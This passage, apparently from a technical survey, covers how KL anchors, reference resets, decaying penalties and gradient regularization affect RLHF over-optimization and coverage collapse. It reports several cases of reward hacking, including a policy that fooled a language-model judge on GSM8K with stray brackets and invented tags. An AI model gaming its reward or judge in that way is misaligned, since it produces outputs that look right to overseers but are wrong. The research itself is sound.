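With a fixed reward, a response's score doesn't depend on the policy, so L is zero and the condition η ≤ α/L² permits any step size, even as α approaches zero. Exact mirror descent never lowers the expected reward and doesn't cycle, so it doesn't need the anchor to damp cycles. With a fixed reward, resets are also equivalent to a smaller α for an exact learner, so the poker results are not evidence that resets beat annealing in ordinary RLHF. Sampling noise remains a problem in both settings, and the late divergence in Kuhn poker is a reason to be cautious about lowering β almost to zero.

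The goal also differs. Poker has exact payoffs, so the bias from a fixed anchor is an error to remove, but a learned preference model can be wrong, just as a reward model can. In the earlier example of over-optimization, response C exploited a flaw and had the highest proxy reward. A preference model based on that reward would favor C over both other responses, so the Nash equilibrium would be to answer C every time. Wang and colleagues warn that training with a general preference model can overfit to the opponent. Replacing the opponent reduces that risk but doesn't correct the preference model.

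Game-based training also does not necessarily improve results when a reliable reward exists. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, trained a model to act as a car dealer and negotiate a high price. Their game-based method, which has a fixed anchor and learns from preferences between conversations, did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the reward itself.

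Ordinary RLHF becomes more like a game when developers keep retraining the reward model on the current policy's responses. The reward then changes with the policy, as win rates do, so training could in principle cycle. Anchoring to a recent version of the policy might help steady it.

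## A summarization experiment comparing fixed, decayed and reset anchors

If the reward model stays the same, training for k rounds at strength β and resetting the anchor between rounds should produce the same policy as training once at β/k. This assumes exact optimization, and Ackermann and colleagues tested whether it holds in ordinary RLHF. On a summarization task, resets gave the best summaries, followed by a decaying β and then a constant one. On a second dataset, resets had no clear advantage over a constant β.

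### The set-up

The TL;DR task is to summarize Reddit posts. The policies were small open models, Pythia (1 and 2.8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion). Ackermann's team fine-tuned each model on human-written summaries and sampled pairs of new summaries from it. As in the work of Gao and colleagues, a gold reward model stood in for people. This model, Skywork-Reward, has 8 billion parameters and picked the better summary in each of 278,496 pairs. The team trained the proxy reward model on those choices, starting from the same weights as the policy.

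For the reinforcement learning, they used a variant of GRPO that leaves out some of its normalization, and sampled eight summaries per post. They compared three ways of setting the anchor. The first keeps β and the reference constant. The second divides β by i in the i-th stage of training and keeps the original reference. The third keeps β constant and replaces the reference with the current policy every 200 steps. The table shows all three for a starting β of 0.3, with a constant β of 0.06 for comparison.

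| Stage | Steps | Constant β | Decayed β | β with resets | Reference with resets | Equivalent β toward the initial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–200 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.30 | initial model | 0.30 |
| 2 | 200–400 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.30 | policy at step 200 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 400–600 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.30 | policy at step 400 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 600–800 | 0.06 | 0.075 | 0.30 | policy at step 600 | 0.075 |
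| 5 | 800–1,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.30 | policy at step 800 | 0.06 |

The decayed column and the last column are identical by design. With exact optimization, both runs would match the constant run at step 1,000.

### Results on summaries

Ackermann and colleagues compared fixed, decayed and reset anchors on Pythia 1B. Decaying β worked notably better than keeping it constant but not as well as resetting the anchor, so the path of training clearly mattered here. The gain from decay is also direct evidence for annealing the penalty in RLHF, though it comes from a single small model.

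They also compared a run at β = 0.06 without resets to one at β = 0.3 with them. At step 1,200, the two had similar proxy rewards, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. (In theory, the two should match exactly at step 1,000. After a sixth full stage, the reset run corresponds to β = 0.05.) The theory predicts similar proxy rewards, but the gap in gold reward means that at least one run had left the path of exact optima.

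Weaker constant penalties still did worse than resets. Ackermann and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL from the initial model for Pythia 1B, and resets outperformed every constant β they tried, from 0.03 to 0.08. That range includes most of the equivalent strengths that a reset run at β = 0.3 passes through, so the result is probably not just due to testing too narrow a range. Gao and colleagues had found that changing β moves a policy along a single curve of gold reward against KL, but in this experiment resets moved the policy to a higher curve.

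For the other models, the experiment compared resets only with a constant β and DPO. The win rate is the share of posts for which the gold model ranks the policy's summary above the human-written one.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning only | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO, constant β | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
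| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets added 16 points for the two smallest models and 8 for Pythia 2.8B, but nothing for Qwen 1.5B. That model already did well with a constant β, so there may have been less over-optimization to prevent. With resets, the smaller Pythia model unexpectedly scored slightly higher than the larger one, which suggests that gaps of a few points are within the noise.

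An earlier paper, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), gives a rough idea of how large that noise is. It trained Pythia 1B with PPO on the same task, using the same gold model. Over three seeds, each with its own fine-tuned model and reward data, the win rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. By that standard, the three large gains are real, and the half-point loss for Qwen 1.5B is within the noise.

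The 2025 paper also includes a small, independent test of resets. Its main method retrains the reward model partway through training, without new labels, by giving more weight to comparisons that resemble the current policy's responses. The method also moves the KL reference and resets the optimizer and the value function (PPO's estimate of future reward), so the paper tests these changes separately, with one seed each.

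| Change to PPO | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| Reset the optimizer and value function only | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| Move the KL reference only | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the reference accounted for most of the improvement, even though the reward model stayed the same. The fresh optimizer contributed almost nothing. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama also varied β in ordinary PPO, and a better β raised the gold score, but not to the level of the full method. Since the full method also retrains the reward model, that sweep is weaker evidence about resets than the later GRPO sweep.

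DPO gained nothing from resets on three of the four models, and the 1.8-point gain on the fourth could easily be noise. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that resets help by keeping the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward model, but DPO has no separate reward model. DPO also kept learning from the same fixed pairs here, whereas GRPO collected new summaries from the policy after every reset. The original study of DPO with a moving reference, covered later, had more favorable results.

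### A second dataset

The advantage of resets mostly disappeared on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, supplied the preference labels and judged the final responses against reference answers. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each penalty separately for each model size and stopped each run early, based on the win rate during training. The last row shows their own method, which they use without a KL penalty.

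| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Constant β | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

They repeated the whole pipeline at 1.5B with two more seeds. Across the three seeds, a constant β scored 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, and resets scored 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%. The averages, 30.4% and 30.6%, are practically the same, and scores vary much more between seeds than between the two methods.

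Resets won on only one seed, the one with the most accurate reward model. This is the opposite of what we would expect if resets worked mainly by protecting against a faulty reward model. Three seeds are too few to settle the question, but the pattern fits a simpler explanation, that resets let the policy move further from the initial model, which helps if the reward model is accurate but otherwise hurts.

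The runs were also short, with planned lengths of 500 steps at 0.5B and 3B and 1,000 steps at 1.5B, before early stopping. At the usual interval of 200 steps, that allows only two resets in the shorter runs and four in the longer one. With two resets and β = 0.3, the equivalent penalty toward the initial model falls only to 0.1, which is one of the two constant values tested at 3B. So the reset runs may never have become much looser than the constant ones. Early stopping could also have hidden a benefit, because a method that mainly delays over-optimization gains little when every run stops near its best point.

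### Why flat optima might help

Ackermann and colleagues explain the summarization results by the shape of the reward around the policy. A maximum is flat if small changes to the model's weights barely lower the expected proxy reward, and sharp if they lower it a lot. They argue that a policy at a flat maximum is less likely to be exploiting the reward model, because an exploit often works only for a narrow range of outputs, as when a wrong answer scores highly only because of its exact formatting.

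Gradient descent with noisy, finite steps already tends slightly toward flat regions, mainly late in training, once the reward has stopped rising. A reset lets the reward rise again, and if the next stage is long enough, the policy then settles in another flat region. On this account, resets work because they make training alternate between these two phases.

The mathematical version uses continuous responses, such as points in space, so that the distance between two responses is well defined. Each response is the policy's mean response plus Gaussian noise Z with a fixed covariance. Let s be the smoothness constant of the proxy reward, meaning that its gradient changes by at most s per unit of distance. If shifting the mean by any distance up to D costs at most ℓ in expected proxy reward, then the slope of the proxy at the mean is at most

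G = ℓ/D + sD/2 + s E‖Z‖

A flatter maximum has a smaller ℓ and therefore a smaller bound on the slope. A pair of responses is sharp if they are within δ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. No sharp pair can exist within a radius r = (K/δ − G)/s of the mean, so the probability of drawing one is at most 2P(‖Z‖ > r). The last term of G doesn't depend on flatness. If the policy's responses are widely spread or the proxy bends quickly, r becomes too small for this probability bound to be useful, however flat the maximum is.

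The second half of the argument connects sharp pairs to errors. Suppose that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Two responses within δ of each other then differ by at most Lδ in true reward, so if K is larger than Lδ, the proxy must be exaggerating the difference in every sharp pair. For a proportion P of sharp pairs,

excess loss ≥ 2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P

The excess loss is the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss in predicting preferences between the policy's own responses, minus the true reward's loss, in nats. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and 10% sharp pairs, it is at least 0.013. For comparison, guessing at random gives a total loss of 0.69.

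This inequality shows that sharp pairs imply errors, but a reward model without sharp pairs can still be inaccurate. For example, a reward model that gives a little extra credit for each additional word has no sharp pairs, yet a policy can exploit it by writing longer and longer answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't rule out convergence to flat but incorrect regions. They also acknowledge that a suitable distance is hard to define for the discrete text that language models produce, and suggest measuring it in the model's internal representations.

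In a Pythia 1B run with resets, the gradient norm jumped and the proxy reward rose quickly after each reset. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient norm fell, as did the sharpness (the largest drop in proxy reward over 32 random changes to the weights) and the reward model's loss on fresh summaries. This is the predicted pattern, but the three quantities could move together simply because each depends on how far the stage has progressed. A stronger test would compare sharpness between the reset run and the decayed run at the same KL.

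The effect of stage length gives some further support. In runs of 1,500 total steps, longer intervals between resets generally gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL. Stages of 400 steps required too many resources, so the experiment used 200. Longer stages give the policy more time to settle into a flat region, but they also bring each stage closer to its exact optimum, as the proximal-point method requires, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

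### Penalizing the gradient directly

If flat optima are what matters, then a developer could aim for them without any anchor. Ackermann and colleagues do this with gradient regularization, which maximizes

E[proxy reward] − γ ‖∇J‖²

where J is the expected proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the weights and γ sets the strength. Differentiating the penalty exactly would be expensive. They use a shortcut studied by Karakida, Takase and colleagues, in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, which computes the gradient, moves the weights a small step along it, computes the gradient again and divides the difference by the step size. In one experiment on mathematics, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

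Gradient regularization had the highest win rate at every model size on AlpacaFarm. Over the three seeds at 1.5B, it averaged 32.6%, compared with 30.4% for a constant β, and resets beat it only on the seed with the best reward model. On the summarization task, strong gradient regularization of Qwen 0.5B brought the reward model's loss on the policy's own samples below its starting value. Ackermann and colleagues didn't see this with a KL penalty or with resets, so if resets do regularize the gradient, they do so more weakly.

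They also trained Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with two kinds of reward. One came from a program that checks the answer, and the other was a score from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer. Both added credit for following a required format. The table shows true accuracy on test problems.

| Method | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Model as judge, 0.5B | Model as judge, 1.5B |
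|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 46.7% | 72.9% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Constant β | 44.3% | 72.4% | 26.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 50.9% | 75.7% | 42.8% | 67.8% |

Dropping the anchor did no harm when a program checked the outputs, but it did severe harm when a model judged them, because the policy learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and invented tags. An anchor prevented the worst of this but also seems to have held back learning. These runs used untuned values of β and γ, so a better β might have narrowed the gap, and none of them used resets or a decaying β.

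Training can go wrong even when the checker is correct. On MATH, a harder set of problems, training without a penalty kept improving accuracy on the easiest questions after step 250 but reduced it on harder ones. On the hardest group, accuracy fell from 15.2% to 14.3% by step 1,000, while with gradient regularization it rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. Overall accuracy was 54.8% without regularization and 57.6% with it. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) reports a related benefit from a different method that seeks flat regions, again with no KL penalty. Its models were more likely to solve a mathematics problem at least once in 256 attempts and about as accurate on a single attempt. This is evidence that flatness preserves variety, but it doesn't show whether flatness keeps a reward model accurate.

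Two later papers describe limitations of a KL penalty. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the penalty ties the policy to the base model's mix of right and wrong answers among those the checker accepts, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. In one experiment, raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty depends only on the policy and the reference, not on which accepted answers are correct. A KL limit therefore keeps exploits rare only if they were rare in the reference and the limit is small. Gradient regularization has a similar limitation because it uses only the proxy's gradient. It can steer the policy away from spikes, but it can't distinguish good flat regions from bad ones.

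### Other reasons why resets might beat decay

Ackermann and colleagues also give a simpler reason for the result with the schedule, one that doesn't depend on flatness. A reset keeps the policy close to the good region it found in the previous stage, whereas a weaker penalty toward the initial model doesn't. At a given β, the penalty after a reset opposes any move away from the current policy, including moves toward responses it has learned to avoid. A decayed penalty still pulls toward the initial model, whose responses are worse on average, and it restrains other changes less. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which varies a constant β on the same task with Pythia 1B, similarly argues that β controls how far the policy moves, but over-optimization also depends on the direction.

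The decayed run may also simply have learned more slowly. Under the simple learning rule from earlier, dm/ds = 1 − βm, suppose that both runs begin stage i from the same optimum. Right after a reset, the new penalty has no slope, so the reward pulls on the policy at full strength. In the decayed run, the penalty still cancels all but 1/i of that pull. If a stage is long enough for the reset run to cover 95% of the way to its next optimum, the decayed run covers 78% in stage 2 and 45% in stage 5. Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, rescales its steps and so probably shrinks the difference. Slower learning would explain a lower reward at the same step, but not the lower gold reward at the same KL that they found for constant penalties.

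The intended equivalence was not exact either, because the program used GRPO's usual penalty, k3 in the loss. The expected gradient of this penalty is that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), and for that divergence k rounds at β are not the same as one round at β/k. In the earlier example with three responses, the ordinary penalty gives response C, the exploit, a probability of 0.26 after either two rounds at β = 1 or one round at β = 0.5. With k3 in the loss, the probability is 0.77 after the two rounds and 0.73 after the one round. The mismatch is small in this example, and it can't be the whole explanation, since moving the reference also helped in the 2025 experiment with PPO, where the penalty was part of the reward.

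The test of decay was narrow. It covered one model, Pythia 1B, and one shape of schedule, which dropped β in steps to a half, a third and so on. A smoother schedule, a slower one or one that stopped at a well-chosen minimum might have done better. Ackermann and colleagues report trying six strengths for the constant penalty and five for resets on this model, but they list none for the schedule, so it may have been tuned less. Resets also have a practical drawback, because each stage has to continue well after its reward has stopped rising.

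Ackermann and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the initial model on summaries, but they did not test whether a policy that had gone through several resets kept the base model's other abilities.

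## A proof that training can stall with a fixed anchor

In the summarization experiment, resets beat both a constant and a decaying β, and one possible reason is that a fixed anchor slows learning. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the initial model already gives the best response one time in six, and prove that policy-gradient training with any constant β, or with no anchor, still takes exponentially many steps to get close to the best possible reward. They also prove that resets avoid this slowdown. Their theorems assume that the reward is correct, so they don't address reward over-optimization.

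### Response coverage

The earlier convergence bound for resets used response coverage, C, which is the average across prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability of an optimal response. Since 1/p is the expected number of samples needed to see such a response, smaller values of C are better. A policy that succeeds half the time on one prompt and 1% of the time on another has C = (2 + 100)/2 = 51. *The Coverage Principle*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, uses coverage to explain how pretraining affects the final model, because the pretraining loss can be a poor predictor.

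With a single prompt and a coverage cost of 6, the highest-scoring of 26 sampled responses is optimal more than 99% of the time. Training should be able to exploit such a good starting point. Huang and colleagues call an algorithm coverage-preserving if the number of samples and gradient steps it needs grows only polynomially with the initial model's coverage cost and with 1/ε, where ε is the allowed shortfall from the best possible average reward.

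### How the best response gets lost

Suppose that each response has its own weight, and that a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its weight. Without a penalty, one step of exact gradient ascent changes the weight of response y by

α π(y) (r(y) − J)

where α is the learning rate and J is the policy's current average reward. The factor π(y) causes the trouble, because it makes training neglect rare responses, however good they are.

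Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has 102 possible responses. The best one has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 6.25%. A near-best response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 33.3%. The other 100 have a reward of 0 and share the remaining 60.4%. The average reward is therefore 0.33, which the best response exceeds by 0.67 and the near-best response by 0.47. On the first step, the best response's weight rises by 0.0625 × 0.67 = 0.042 times the learning rate. The near-best response's weight rises by 0.333 × 0.47 = 0.157 times the learning rate, almost four times as much.

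Each bad response has a probability of only 0.6%, so training hardly lowers its weight. The bad responses become less likely mainly because the near-best response's weight grows so large, which makes the best response less likely too. The table shows the calculation for a learning rate of 0.2 and no penalty.

| Gradient steps | Best response | Near-best response | 100 bad responses | Average reward | π(y)(r(y) − J) for the best response |
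|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 33% | 60% | 0.33 | 0.042 |
| 35 | 4.4% | 62% | 34% | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| 83 | 2.1% | 84% | 14% | 0.69 | 0.006 |
| 193 | 0.8% | 95% | 5% | 0.76 | 0.002 |

The average reward more than doubles while the coverage cost rises from 16 to over 130. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. Among the exact optima described earlier, which multiply each probability by exp(m r), a policy with the same average reward of 0.76 would give the best response 23% of the time.

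The best response eventually recovers, but very slowly. Once the bad responses have almost disappeared, each step narrows the gap between the weights of the best and near-best responses by about 0.4 times the learning rate times the best response's probability. If that probability has fallen to one in 1,000, the two responses become equally likely only after about 12,500 more steps. The average reward stays close to 0.8 until shortly before then, so a developer watching it would probably conclude that training had finished.

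This example depends on partial credit. If a program awards only 0 or 1, the average reward on a single prompt is the probability of an optimal response, so optimal responses can't become rarer while the average reward rises. With many prompts, the average can still rise while some prompts get worse, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. The earlier experiment on MATH, where accuracy kept improving on the easiest questions and fell on the hardest, fits this pattern, though it could have other causes.

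Policy gradients also aren't always slow. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* that, for a class of linear models, one variant needs close to the minimum number of reward evaluations when the base model already has a reasonable chance of giving the right response.

### Why a penalty toward the initial model doesn't prevent it

A strong penalty would keep the policy near the initial model and so preserve its coverage, but it would also prevent the policy from becoming near-optimal. The proof makes this conflict precise with a problem defined for a target shortfall ε. The best response has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 1/6. A near-best response has a reward of 1 − 3ε and an initial probability of 1/3. About 1/ε responses with zero reward share the remaining probability of 1/2.

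Any response other than the best one loses at least 3ε in reward. To get within ε of the maximum, the policy must therefore give the best response at least two-thirds of the time, which makes it at least twice as likely as the near-best one. At the exact optimum of the penalized objective, the ratio of their probabilities is ½ exp(3ε/β). It reaches 2 only if

β ≤ 3ε/log 4 ≈ 2.2ε

For ε = 0.001, β can be at most about 0.0022. The penalty adds β log(π_ref/π) to the effective reward of a response that has become rarer. At β = 0.0022, a response that has become 1,000 times rarer gets a bonus of only 0.015. The gradient multiplies both the reward and this bonus by the response's current probability. As the response becomes rarer, the bonus grows only logarithmically while the probability shrinks in direct proportion, so the pull back toward the initial model fades when the response is very rare.

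Huang and colleagues prove that for any constant β above zero and any fixed learning rate α up to 0.2, training needs at least

exp(1/(4√ε)) / (630 α √ε)

steps before the policy reaches a shortfall of ε and stays there. Along the way, the coverage cost rises from 6 to more than exp(1/(4√ε))/7, with the average reward increasing at every step of the collapse. Without a penalty, the lower bound on the number of steps is even larger, at 2 exp(1/(16ε))/(315α). The table gives both bounds at α = 0.2. For comparison, the last column shows 1/ε³, the rate at which the guarantee for one algorithm with resets grows on this problem, leaving out constants and logarithms.

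| Allowed shortfall ε | Minimum steps, constant β | Minimum steps, no penalty | 1/ε³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 16 | 10⁶ |
| 0.001 | about 680 | about 4 × 10²⁵ | 10⁹ |
| 0.0001 | about 6 × 10¹⁰ | about 10²⁷⁰ | 10¹² |

With a constant β, the theorem proves almost nothing at a shortfall of 1%, and it proves an advantage for resets only at shortfalls below 0.0001. Few developers need to come that close to the maximum of a learned reward. The theorem is more useful for showing that training can stall even with exact gradients, no shared weights and a good initial model. Earlier lower bounds relied on sampling noise, interference between weights or an initial model that rarely gave the best response.

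The proof also covers only plain gradient ascent. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, takes larger steps relative to the gradient when gradients are small, which might shorten the plateau. But when training uses sampled responses, a batch may not contain the best response, and then no optimizer can learn directly from that response's reward.

### Strong penalties with resets

The remedy is to use approximate policy mirror descent (APMD), a general template for the reset methods discussed earlier, and apply a strong KL penalty in every round. The final policy can now be good even with a strong penalty, because the small improvements from each round add up.

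As described earlier, if each round comes close enough to its exact optimum, the final policy has almost the same guarantee as exact mirror descent. The theorem also shows that, on most prompts, every intermediate policy gives an optimal response at least half as often as the initial model does. This holds for at least 72% of prompts with 10 rounds and 79% with 100.

A strong penalty makes each round easier because it keeps the round's optimum close to the starting policy. Gradient ascent slows down when the optimum is far more likely than the current policy to give some responses. For the linear models described below, Huang and colleagues bound the ratio of those probabilities by exp(4B/β), where β is the strength of the penalty and B measures the scale of the rewards. The bound is about 55 at β = B and more than 10¹⁷ at β = B/10.

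They tested this on the problem with 102 responses, using exact gradients and a learning rate of 1. For the fixed anchor, they chose β = 0.042, close to the strongest penalty that still allows an average reward of 0.99.

| Anchor | β | Steps to reach an average reward of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.042 | 7,364 |
| Reset every 100 steps | 1.28 | 2,911 |
| Reset every 10 steps | 1.28 | 520 |

By the addition rule from the proximal-point method, 29 exact rounds at β = 1.28 are equivalent to one problem at β = 0.044. The run with resets every 100 steps was therefore moving toward nearly the same policy as the fixed-anchor run, but it took a better path and got there 2.5 times sooner.

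Resetting every 10 steps was faster still, even though those rounds must have ended further from their exact optima, so the theorem's accuracy condition is evidently stricter than this problem requires. But resets can also be too frequent. The KL penalty has zero slope just after a reset, so a run that resets after every gradient step behaves as if it had no penalty. Huang and colleagues note that many recipes take only one to four gradient steps per batch. If such a recipe also reset the reference after each batch, the penalty would have very little effect.

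### Which algorithms the guarantees cover

To count gradient steps and samples, Huang and colleagues assume a softmax-linear policy, which gives response y a probability proportional to exp(φ(x, y)·θ), where φ is a fixed list of features and training changes only the weights θ. This is a simplified picture of training on top of a frozen pretrained network. They also assume that the reward is linear in the same features, so the policy can represent the exact optimum of every round. The scale B is the length of the longest feature vector times the length of the reward's weight vector.

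The guarantees cover simplified versions of several algorithms. In the table, C is the initial model's coverage cost, and the step counts omit constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | What it does in each round | β | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-NoClip | maximizes reward minus KL, reusing one batch | B | C B³/ε³ |
| PPO-Lite | the same, with PPO's clipping | the maximum reward | no general bound |
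| KimiPO | fits log-ratios to rewards minus their mean | grows as 1/√ε | C^(5/4) B^(7/2)/ε^(7/2) |
| KimiPO-Norm | the same, with a more exact baseline | proportional to B | C B³/ε³ |
| Rebel-OnPolicy | fits log-ratio differences between pairs of responses | 2B/log(2C) | C B³/ε³ |

PPO-Lite has a guarantee on the number of samples it needs, which holds beyond linear models if an optimizer can solve each round accurately enough. The theorem sets the clipping range from the penalty coefficient β. With β equal to the maximum reward, the range for the probability ratio is 0.14 to 7.4, far wider than PPO's usual 0.8 to 1.2. An upper limit of 1.2 would correspond to a β about 11 times the maximum reward. In this analysis, clipping reduces the number of samples needed but doesn't replace the penalty, and it is still unknown whether clipping alone can preserve coverage.

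These versions also leave out parts of the real algorithms. They treat a whole response as one action, whereas PPO and GRPO compute probability ratios for each token. They use raw rewards, but GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of responses and divides by the group's standard deviation. With clipping, even subtracting an average can change which policy is optimal.

The Kimi-style algorithms come from the training of Kimi K1.5 and K2, two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Instead of subtracting a KL penalty, they minimize the average of

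(β log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − r(x, y) + r̄(x))²

where π_t is the policy at the start of the round and r̄ is its average reward on the prompt. The reference sits inside the log-ratio, so updating π_t is a reset. The exact optimum of the round would make the squared term zero if r̄ were replaced by β log E[exp(r/β)], which is never smaller than the average. Using the average instead adds an extra penalty, equal to the average over prompts of the square of β KL(π_t ‖ π). *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) likewise finds that this makes updates more cautious, especially while the model solves only a small fraction of its problems. In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, KimiPO needs a stronger penalty to control the resulting bias, and therefore more rounds.

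Collecting fresh responses does not by itself reset the anchor. Online DPO samples new pairs from the current policy but keeps the initial model in its log-ratios. Huang and colleagues show that a squared-loss version has the same optimum as the fixed-anchor objective, and they argue that it is prone to the same collapse.

### Whether a decaying β would also stall

The lower bound applies when β stays constant for the whole run. Huang and colleagues do not extend it to a β that changes over time, so they leave open whether training can stall in the same way when β decays and the reference stays fixed.

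The proof uses the condition β ≤ 2.2ε from the first step. It also appears to work for a changing β that never exceeds that level. A schedule that starts with a strong penalty is different because the early penalty can preserve coverage. The best response only becomes more likely as β falls along the path of exact optima, so coverage would not collapse in a run that followed this path closely.

The previous section compared decay with resets under an idealized learning rule, but the comparison also holds for ordinary gradient ascent on softmax-linear policies. The gradient is β Σ(θ* − θ), where θ* is the weight vector at the penalized optimum and Σ is the covariance of the features under the current policy. If both runs start stage i from the same exact optimum, their gradients differ only in the factor β, so the decayed run follows the same curve i times more slowly. The decayed run could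 catch up if its learning rate were i times larger or the stage were i times longer. Lengthening the stages this way would make 29 of them take as long as 1 + 2 + … + 29 = 435 ordinary stages.

This suggests that a slow enough decay can avoid the exponential delay, though it takes many more steps than resets. It isn't a proof, because real stages end before reaching their exact optima, and the errors affect the two runs differently. But it means the lower bound for constant penalties is weak evidence against annealing.

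### If the reward is wrong

Coverage counts the responses that score highest on the reward used in training. If that reward is a flawed proxy, the highest-scoring response may be an exploit, in which case an algorithm that preserves coverage is guaranteed to find the exploit efficiently.

In the earlier example with three responses, the initial model gives the good answer B 9% of the time and the exploit C 1% of the time, and C has twice B's proxy reward. On the first step of ordinary gradient ascent, B's weight rises about four times as fast as C's because C is so rare. On the path of exact optima, which resets follow more closely, C's weight rises twice as fast as B's. Gradient ascent is slow because it updates the weights of rare responses slowly, and in this example that would also delay the exploit.

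The theorems therefore don't explain the main result of the summarization experiment, in which resets gave a higher gold reward at a similar proxy reward. Better optimization would explain a higher proxy reward, but a higher gold reward depends on which responses the reward model overrates.

The guarantees also don't limit drift. They preserve the probability of optimal responses to the training prompts, but nothing in the objective preserves the initial model's abilities on other tasks.

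## Long reasoning runs: resets, rising penalties and no penalty

Developers now run reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on mathematics, code and puzzles, where a program can check most answers. The reward in these runs is close to correct, so they provide little evidence about reward over-optimization. They mainly test whether an anchor keeps a long run stable and whether it lets the policy change enough to learn. Few of them compare two anchors with all else equal, and much of the published evidence is recipes that worked.

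### NVIDIA's prolonged training

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) applied NVIDIA's prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model that could already write long chains of reasoning. Training used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and took about 16,000 GPU-hours. Programs scored the answers, giving 0 or 1 for mathematics and science and partial credit elsewhere.

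The loss included a k3 penalty with β = 0.0001. At this β, with rewards between 0 and 1, the earlier bound allows the optimal policy to be up to 10,000 nats from its reference. The penalty therefore hardly limits which policy an ideal learner would reach, so any benefit must come from its effect on the path of training.

The researchers nevertheless found that the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and that the policy's updates shrank. To counter this, they used hard resets, which make a recent copy of the policy the new reference and restart the optimizer. They reset when validation scores fell or stopped improving, or when the KL divergence jumped, rather than on a fixed schedule.

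| Run | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | hard reset, same settings | scores kept improving |
| 3 | added instruction-following problems | responses suddenly grew longer, mostly through repetition |
| 4 and 5 | penalized responses that did not end properly | gains leveled off |
| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per prompt instead of 16, two hard resets | scores and response lengths rose again |
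| 8 | longer context limit, back to 16 responses | small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

Over the eight runs, scores improved by about 15% on mathematics, 14% on coding, 25% on science questions and 55% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from better formatting, because the initial model put its answers in the wrong tags even on easy puzzles.

The comparison between the first two runs comes closest to testing resets. When the researchers extended run 1 without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply, whereas run 2 kept improving with the same settings and a reset. But the reset changed both the reference and the optimizer, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. The later runs also changed the data, the reward or the number of responses, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of their resets.

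*Scaling Up RL* includes a controlled test of the penalty, but only of its effect on entropy, the variety of the policy's output. Entropy collapsed early with β = 0, and a β of 0.0001 reduced the collapse. Two other methods also reduced it, including raising the upper limit on PPO's probability ratio. Using the k3 estimator in the loss may have mattered, because k3 discourages the policy from dropping responses that the reference would have given.

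### How could so weak a penalty hold training back?

The noise in k3 is one possible explanation. k3 scales the penalty's pull on each token by 1 − π_ref/π, so the pull is at most 0.0001 on a token that has become more probable, compared with about 1 for a typical rescaled reward. The pull reaches 1 only when a token has become about 10,000 times less probable than under the reference. The policy rarely produces such tokens, but a batch can contain millions of tokens, and each rare one causes a large, noisy update.

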